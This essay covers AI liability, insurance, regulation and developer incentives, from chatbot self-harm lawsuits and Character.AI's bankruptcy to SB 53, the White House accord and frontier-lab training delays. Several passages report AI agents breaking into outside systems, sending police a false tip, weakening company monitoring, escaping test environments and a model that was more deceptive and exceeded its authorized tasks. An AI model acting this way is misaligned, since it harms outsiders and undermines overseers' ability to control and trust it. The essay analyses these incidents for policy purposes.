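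It is also unclear whether software counts as a product. A standard summary of US law, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, defines products as "tangible personal property". But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia had brought the case after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

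A company may also argue that users shouldn't rely on what its AI tells them. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court rejected that defense in June 2026 and held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves.

### The EU's new rules for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

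A claimant must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When a company builds a defective model into its own product, the victim can sue both that company and the model's developer, so neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

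The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files, but not a breach of privacy alone, so the stranger whose address leaked would have to rely on data protection law. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defense. AI developers may use this defense often, because they regularly learn about a model's behavior only after releasing it.

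### Which safety changes followed the lawsuits?

The lawsuits over self-harm offer the best evidence so far on whether liability changes AI products. The table lists the main changes that followed the early cases, along with the other pressures the companies faced at the time.

| Lawsuit | Changes that followed | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI, October 2024 | Helpline pop-ups and stricter limits for minors, announced the same day | National press coverage of her son's death |
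| Two Texas families against Character.AI, December 2024 | A separate model for teenagers, announced within days, and weekly reports for parents in March 2025 | An investigation by Texas's attorney general |
| Three families against Character.AI, September 2025 | A block on open-ended chats for under-18s, announced six weeks later | A federal inquiry and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors |
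| Raine's parents against OpenAI, August 2025 | Parental controls in September, retraining for conversations about suicide in October, age prediction from January 2026 | The federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |

Some of these changes came too quickly for the lawsuit to have been the original cause. A helpline pop-up takes more than a day to design and test, so Character.AI must have started work before Garcia filed her suit. Three weeks before Raine's parents sued, OpenAI said it was improving how ChatGPT detected distress. The lawsuits may only have sped up the changes. But the threat of a lawsuit can also influence a company before anyone files one, and by then OpenAI had watched Character.AI fight similar claims for ten months.

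The block on under-18s is stronger evidence of outside pressure because it shut young users out of the main product. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its steps "more conservative than our peers". But the company also mentioned questions from regulators when it announced the block, a day after the Senate bill appeared.

Meta's experience suggests that publicity can produce similar changes. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. No lawsuit over a chatbot death had prompted this change, but Meta was facing many other child-safety lawsuits.

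In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing suicides and delusions, mainly through GPT-4o, which its fans had fought to keep. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have prompted the removal, but low use alone would have been enough reason for it.

State governments then sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported that month. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

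It is too early to link product changes to the states' suits. Claims that a company misled consumers are easier to win than the families' claims because they generally don't require proof that the product caused a particular death. But OpenAI could reduce its exposure to such claims either by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less.

In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and was also a defendant, joined the settlement. The companies didn't disclose the terms, so other developers can't learn from them what the failures cost or which safeguards would have prevented the lawsuits. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of liability, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft with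 no expert investigation of what went wrong.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had $50 million to $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

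Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. The company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive. Between January and August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, so it would have lost money even without legal or staff costs.

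The bankruptcy still shows what can happen to victims when a company runs out of money. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. If the court agrees, the new owner can run the app without inheriting the old lawsuits, and anyone with an unpaid claim must rely on whatever money the bankrupt company has.

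That sum is small. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid for the app of just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and a $20 million offer from Disney, mainly to license some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the app bid at $24.7 million. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

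Suppose ten more families each won $20 million and had to share about $52 million with creditors owed another $50 million. Debts would total $250 million, so if everyone received the same percentage of what they were owed, each family would get about $4.2 million, or 21% of its award. Families would probably get less, because lawyers and secured lenders are paid first. A family might recover the rest from a richer defendant such as Google, but only if it could prove that Google was also responsible.

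This doesn't prove that Character.AI neglected safety because it couldn't pay for the harm. It blocked minors while losing money, and a company indifferent to lawsuits and regulators would have had little reason to do that. State governments also have some influence over the sale through the bankruptcy court. Giella reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the original plan to sell user data, and the deal now excludes the accounts of under-18s.

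The largest developers are in a very different position. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, so Trout thinks such a bill would be very unlikely to bankrupt them. It could easily have bankrupted many startups. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their investors might have provided the money or pulled out. The figures date from mid-2025, and both companies have grown considerably since.

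Trout doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem for the leading developers. His intuition is that if their chief executives had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, they would probably behave much as they do now, because the race for market share matters more to them. If he is right, a company's ability to pay for harm doesn't guarantee that it will prioritize preventing it.

### The argument in Washington over strict liability

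In autumn 2026, liability became a popular idea in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A bipartisan group of senators went further and proposed making both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for their misuse (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

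A series of accidents with AI agents made the debate urgent. One of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. One of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On October 9, the president's AI task force told companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the damage, but didn't specify the consequences for failing to do so.

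Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to make developers invest in safety, since few precedents establish who pays for the acts of a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Strict liability would settle the question of care by making developers liable however careful they were. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares it to the rule for people who keep dangerous animals such as tigers.

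In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that US courts could apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they already do to activities such as blasting with explosives, which stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Porcaro thinks advanced AI qualifies because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for computer systems. But courts are less likely to apply strict liability to common activities, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so the argument is stronger for testing an agent that can hack than for selling a writing assistant. The rule also mainly covers physical harm, so a company that lost only data might not be covered.

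Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could have two side effects. One is curtailing open-source AI, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't withdraw it, monitor its users or charge them for the risk. If the developer had to pay for every harm, it might stop publishing models, and researchers and small companies would lose access to them. Foreign developers beyond the reach of US courts could continue as before. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a model is riskier if nobody can withdraw it, and that its developer should consider this before publishing.

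Developers might also move into their customers' businesses. Suppose a company sells legal advice based on a language model and earns $10 million a year before paying the model's developer a $1 million fee. If a new law makes the developer pay an average of $1.5 million a year for bad advice, the developer loses $500,000 a year. It could raise its fee, as Tsoy's model predicts. Or it could sell legal advice itself, keep the whole $10 million and decide on every safeguard. That might make the product safer, but people seeking legal advice would have fewer companies to choose from.

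### How an insurer can set safety terms

A company can buy insurance against lawsuits, but it then has less reason to prevent accidents because someone else pays for them. This problem is known as moral hazard, and it means insurers need ways to keep their customers careful.

The most obvious way insurers can encourage safety is through price. Suppose an online shop wants cover for a $5 million loss, and the insurer thinks the shop's AI customer-service agent has a 2% chance of causing one each year. The insurer must charge at least $100,000 a year to cover expected claims. If a second system that checks the agent's actions halves the risk, the insurer can charge $50,000 less. The shop will add the system if it costs less than $50,000 a year, even if customers never notice it.

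The insurer can also make the shop pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover refunds that the agent makes without human approval. It can test the agent before selling the policy and investigate after an accident. With hundreds of customers, it could learn which safeguards prevent claims, which no single shop could find out alone.

But an insurer cares only about harm that leads to claims, so leaks that nobody traces to the shop give it no reason to demand better privacy.

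Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Trout found that brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, even though few policies mentioned AI. But insurers were adding more exclusions. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG had no plans to use its exclusions then. By September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) had proposed four government measures to build a stronger market.

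An insurance exclusion can make a wealthy company more careful, because it must pay for its own accidents. But a company with few assets may go without cover, leaving victims with nobody who can pay and no insurer to inspect the product.

### What cyber insurance did and did not achieve

Insurance against hacking is the closest precedent. For years, insurers competed for customers with low prices and short questionnaires, and had little idea which security measures worked. Then ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses. The broker Marsh found that US prices more than doubled in late 2021. Many insurers began refusing customers who lacked basic protections, such as backups and a second login step for staff.

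These demands probably improved security at companies that had neglected it. But insurers made them only after losing money, and asked for a few basic measures that they could easily check. AI insurers can't yet draw up a similar list with much confidence, because nobody knows how far most safeguards reduce the risk.

Insurers also learned less from attacks than they could have. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people in the field and found that lawyers often took charge of investigations after a breach and discouraged written reports because an opponent could use them in court. Fear of liability left insurers with less information about how to prevent future attacks. The same could easily happen with AI accidents.

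### Could developers insure one another?

Dattani and colleagues propose a mutual insurer that the leading AI developers would own and fund together. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's accidents, and pay for shared safety research. If five developers shared losses equally, a $10 billion accident at one of them would cost each of the others $2 billion, so each would want to know how careful the others were. The developers would also understand the technology far better than an ordinary insurer does.

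Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear by itself. He suggests the government should require developers to insure against catastrophes and bar each from using an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and Dattani and Kvist helped found it, so all three have a commercial interest in a larger insurance market. Their argument is still plausible, because the insurer's members would have money at stake, unlike many of Gujarat's auditors.

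The members would also be rivals, so a developer might refuse to show the others how its models work. A reviewer that saw only summaries could miss a crucial fact, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Members could also agree to review one another leniently, or set standards that smaller competitors couldn't afford to meet.

### Harm larger than the company

Insurance for AI companies is small compared with the disasters that some experts fear. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. $300 million is only 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the limit of commercial insurance. Policies also almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely ways for an accident to become a catastrophe.

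Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance, and one of its models could cause a $500 billion disaster. A $200 million safeguard would make the disaster less likely by 0.1 percentage points. This would prevent an average of $500 million in harm, so society should want it. But even under strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer an average of only $100 million and the insurer $20 million, because the developer can't lose more than its assets and the insurer can't lose more than its coverage. Their combined savings of $120 million are less than the $200 million cost, so neither has a financial reason to pay for the safeguard.

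Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disaster. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If an accident did $10 million of harm, a court could usually add about $90 million at most, even if the accident nearly caused a disaster. The three attorneys general who support Tesla's appeal want a much lower limit.

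Trout suggests that the government could act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on risk. Developers would pay the premium before any accident, so it could influence their decisions even about disasters so severe that no court would be left to hear a claim. The government would still have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower estimate.

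## What constrains the developers of the most capable models?

No government yet charges AI developers a premium for the risk of disaster. The companies that build the most capable models must follow a few new laws and have a voluntary agreement with the White House. Otherwise, they decide for themselves how much to prioritize safety.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and separate duties for general-purpose models. The strictest of these model duties apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶. Most of the duties in these two laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

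| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Applies from | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Not in advance, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
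| AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, show that the system complies | The same | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Sometimes, because some products need a notified body's approval |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | No |

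The EU had planned to apply the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 but postponed them.

None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before it releases a general-purpose model. EU law comes closest, because the Commission can demand evidence about a model and have it taken off the market. By the time it does, people may have used the model for months, and nobody can recall published weights.

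Only the EU's fines are large enough to worry a big developer. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that company's revenue.

SB 53 still gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. If a company's published framework says it will test every new model for help with biological weapons, skipping the test becomes illegal. But the company writes the framework, so it chooses most of its own thresholds and can limit its obligations by promising less. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

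Both state laws also define which models they cover by the computing power used to train them. A developer that learns to train more efficiently could build a very capable model that neither law covers.

The state laws may not last, either. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to block state AI regulation without offering any federal rules in exchange. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed that attempt and wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

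### Promises to the White House

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September goes further than American law in some respects. Mascellino reports that it has four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes what the others find. The companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other people's systems.

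The accord itself gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed some with the president's AI task force, according to Stan:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form the internal safety team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

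The auditors' work itself has no deadline, and each company sets its own minimum standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

A company that ignored the accord could still be penalized. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception if the promise mattered to customers. The administration can also take government business away from a developer, though it did this to Anthropic because the company kept a safeguard.

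In October the task force demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately, which sounds more like law. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The demand followed Anthropic's report of its agent's 20 visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. Such a harmless incident would probably not count as critical under SB 53, so the demand covers more than the law does. But the demand states no penalty, so a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident can't tell what it risks by staying silent.

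### Models that work inside the company

Developers can use a new model for their own coding and experiments while they are still testing whether it is safe to sell. They therefore often use their strongest models internally first, and may never sell some of them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. A developer that keeps a model from its own researchers for a month may lose research time as well as sales.

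Most of the outside pressures on a product don't apply when a developer uses a model internally. No customer can refuse to buy, and the EU's new rules on defective products cover only what a company puts on the market. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also largely exclude models that a company uses only for its own processes. SB 53, however, requires large developers to assess whether internal use could lead to a catastrophe, including through a model that evades oversight, and to send the state regular summaries. The White House accord also covers training. An outsider harmed by an internal agent can sue for negligence, but only after the harm is done.

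Such harm has already happened. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Some agents got into outside systems, and others weakened the company's monitoring. Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident, Mascellino reports.

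A developer has selfish reasons to control its internal agents, since they work close to its most valuable secrets. Its staff can also watch an internal agent more closely than a customer would. But the developer's self-interest does little to protect outsiders whose data an agent copies.

### Two delays at OpenAI

Little forces these developers to prioritize safety, so those that give up time or money for it may be acting from conviction. They may also fear regulation, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Three decisions in autumn 2026 give some idea of how much each motive matters.

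Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it went a few weeks without a new flagship to sell.

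Sincere concern for safety is a plausible explanation, because managers let a failed test stop a release, whereas in April 2025 they had overruled testers who felt that a ChatGPT update was slightly off. But OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since business customers would have complained about an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions. After the summer's break-ins, the company also risked lawsuits if it released the model, because a victim's lawyer could have shown a jury that OpenAI knew about the fault and sold the model anyway. Fear of regulation is harder to assess. The news came out a day before the White House accord, when a scandal would have been especially awkward, but OpenAI may have made the decision earlier.

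The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Pressure from customers can't explain this pause, because the model was not for sale. But OpenAI paused after an incident, and another break-in so soon after the others would have been very damaging in court and in the press. A company that cared only about lawsuits would have fixed the same flaw, perhaps just as quickly, so the pause shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously but doesn't show why.

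### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

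Liability is a weak explanation here, since nobody can sue over a model that doesn't exist yet. Fear of regulation doesn't fit well either, because Amodei was asking for more regulation. Anthropic might gain from rules that rivals struggle to meet, but that would be a reason to shape the law rather than fear it.

Apart from conviction, the main possible explanation for the delay is reputation. Amodei announced it in an essay that presented Anthropic as an example to follow. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Dave Karpf had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its share sale when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). A slowdown that everyone joined would help the leader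 stay ahead.

But Anthropic delayed its training before it knew how investors would react, and investors often punish delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports this. Conviction is therefore a more plausible explanation for this delay than for either of OpenAI's decisions. The main doubt is whether Anthropic gave up as much as it seems to have, because outsiders can't tell whether it had the chips, data and staff ready to begin in November.

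Employees may have influenced all three decisions. Good AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that recruits may name a practice just to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what researchers want.

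### What six weeks buys

Anthropic's delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a median estimate of two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed, so when training starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

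Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much these waits would delay three milestones if developers kept to them throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

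| Wait before research use | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

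The estimates measure only time, while Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of work stopped a thief from copying the model's weights, it could be worth far more than three days. But Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock doubt that his proposals would gain that much time. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

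### Why slowing down alone is hard

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how competition can make developers neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

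A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals, which ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat and expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Or it can choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, win, and expect slightly less than *s* − *d*. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

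*s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, capped at 1, because any more safety would tempt the follower to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety.

Both conditions for danger are present in AI. The leading American companies are closely matched, and Amodei puts their lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which amounts to a high value of *e*. The model also implies that Anthropic can't reduce the danger much by delaying on its own if a less careful rival then wins.

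The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. The model has one race with one winner, and each unit of safety gained reduces speed by the same amount. Real developers release many models, learn from one another's accidents, and sometimes find that a safer model sells better. They can also respond if a rival becomes less careful, which gives them a chance to cooperate.

### What rivals may agree on

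Cooperation would help both teams in the example. If both chose complete safety, the leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could raise its payoff to nearly 0.8 by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. An agreement therefore needs someone to check that both sides are keeping it.

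Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, expect to share the benefits, and lose little if a rival cheats. Outside inspectors can build that trust, which is why Amodei's plan starts with them. The plan then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later with governments such as China's. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to the plan.

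US antitrust law limits what companies can agree on by themselves. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could count as such an agreement. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

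Companies can usually share safety research and develop common tests with much less legal risk than they would face by agreeing to slow down. The White House accord commits its signers to regular meetings on standards and best practices. If companies want to slow down together, the legally safest route is a law that applies to all of them, since a company that obeys a law isn't making an agreement with its rivals.

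Lifland thinks even a national slowdown would be too short. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants developers to pause their research while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree partly because Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in the next year or two.

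### What became of earlier promises

AI companies had made voluntary commitments before the September accord. In 2023, leading companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including to test their models before release and protect their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

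These scores measure disclosure, and a company may guard its weights well without saying how. But if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept a promise, the promise puts little pressure on it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and a few more joined later. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. That is a fairly good record for a promise that anyone can check. But Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. TIME reported that 60 British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and that Google denied it.

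Companies can also rewrite their frameworks when rivals catch up. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, according to TIME. The company argued that stopping on its own would not help while competitors continued. That November it delayed training although it was free not to, so weakening a promise doesn't always make a company less cautious.

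### Assessors inside the companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October the company gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Having to agree on the scope gives OpenAI some influence over which questions the assessors investigate.

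Access to raw evidence could prevent the kind of failure that occurred with the 737 MAX, and METR has already shown some independence. In November, it said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its own estimate, because it might help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since Armstrong and colleagues found that races can become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

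Anthropic compares the METR team to examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners represent a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. Amodei wants the law to require embedded assessors at every frontier company and to let the government block the release and internal use of any model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both ideas, but he expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them.

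## Which safety properties get funded and which do not?

Outside assessors now see more of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, but the public still knows little about how much any developer spends on safety or which properties it funds. One way to predict the spending is to apply the conditions that explained differences between markets to each property, as the table does for eight properties. The last column assumes that developers respond only to customers, courts and investors, and not to their own beliefs about safety or to safety laws.

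| Property | Main victims of a failure | Who can detect it | Who would pay for improvement | Predicted investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reliability | Users and deployers | Anyone who checks the answer | Most customers | High |
| Resistance to hijacked instructions | Deployers and their customers | Deployers, if they read their logs | Businesses that use agents | High for known attacks |
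| Privacy | Customers, and strangers whose data leak | Often nobody | Businesses, for their own data | High for customers, low for strangers |
| Inoffensive output | Users, and companies whose names appear on the product | Anyone with a screenshot | Consumer brands | High |
| Protection of children | Children and their families | Parents, often too late | Developers that fear lawsuits | Low at first, then rising |
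| Refusal to help with weapons or cyberattacks | The public | Specialist testers | Hardly any customers | Low |
| Staying within authorized tasks | Deployers, and outsiders whose systems an agent enters | Deployers, from logs | Businesses and investors | High for deployers, low for outsiders |
| Honesty toward overseers | Anyone who relies on the oversight | Few people, because the failure hides itself | Mainly the developer | Low |

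An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding commands in something the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its owner. Overseers are the people and monitoring programs that check what a model is doing.

Two of the predictions differ depending on who is harmed. The online shop would pay to stop its customer-service agent from granting unauthorized refunds. It would pay less to stop the agent from probing another company's website, unless that company could trace the probe back to the shop.

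No public data sort spending by these eight properties, so the main evidence is what companies publish.

### Research on large-scale risks

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on ways to build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

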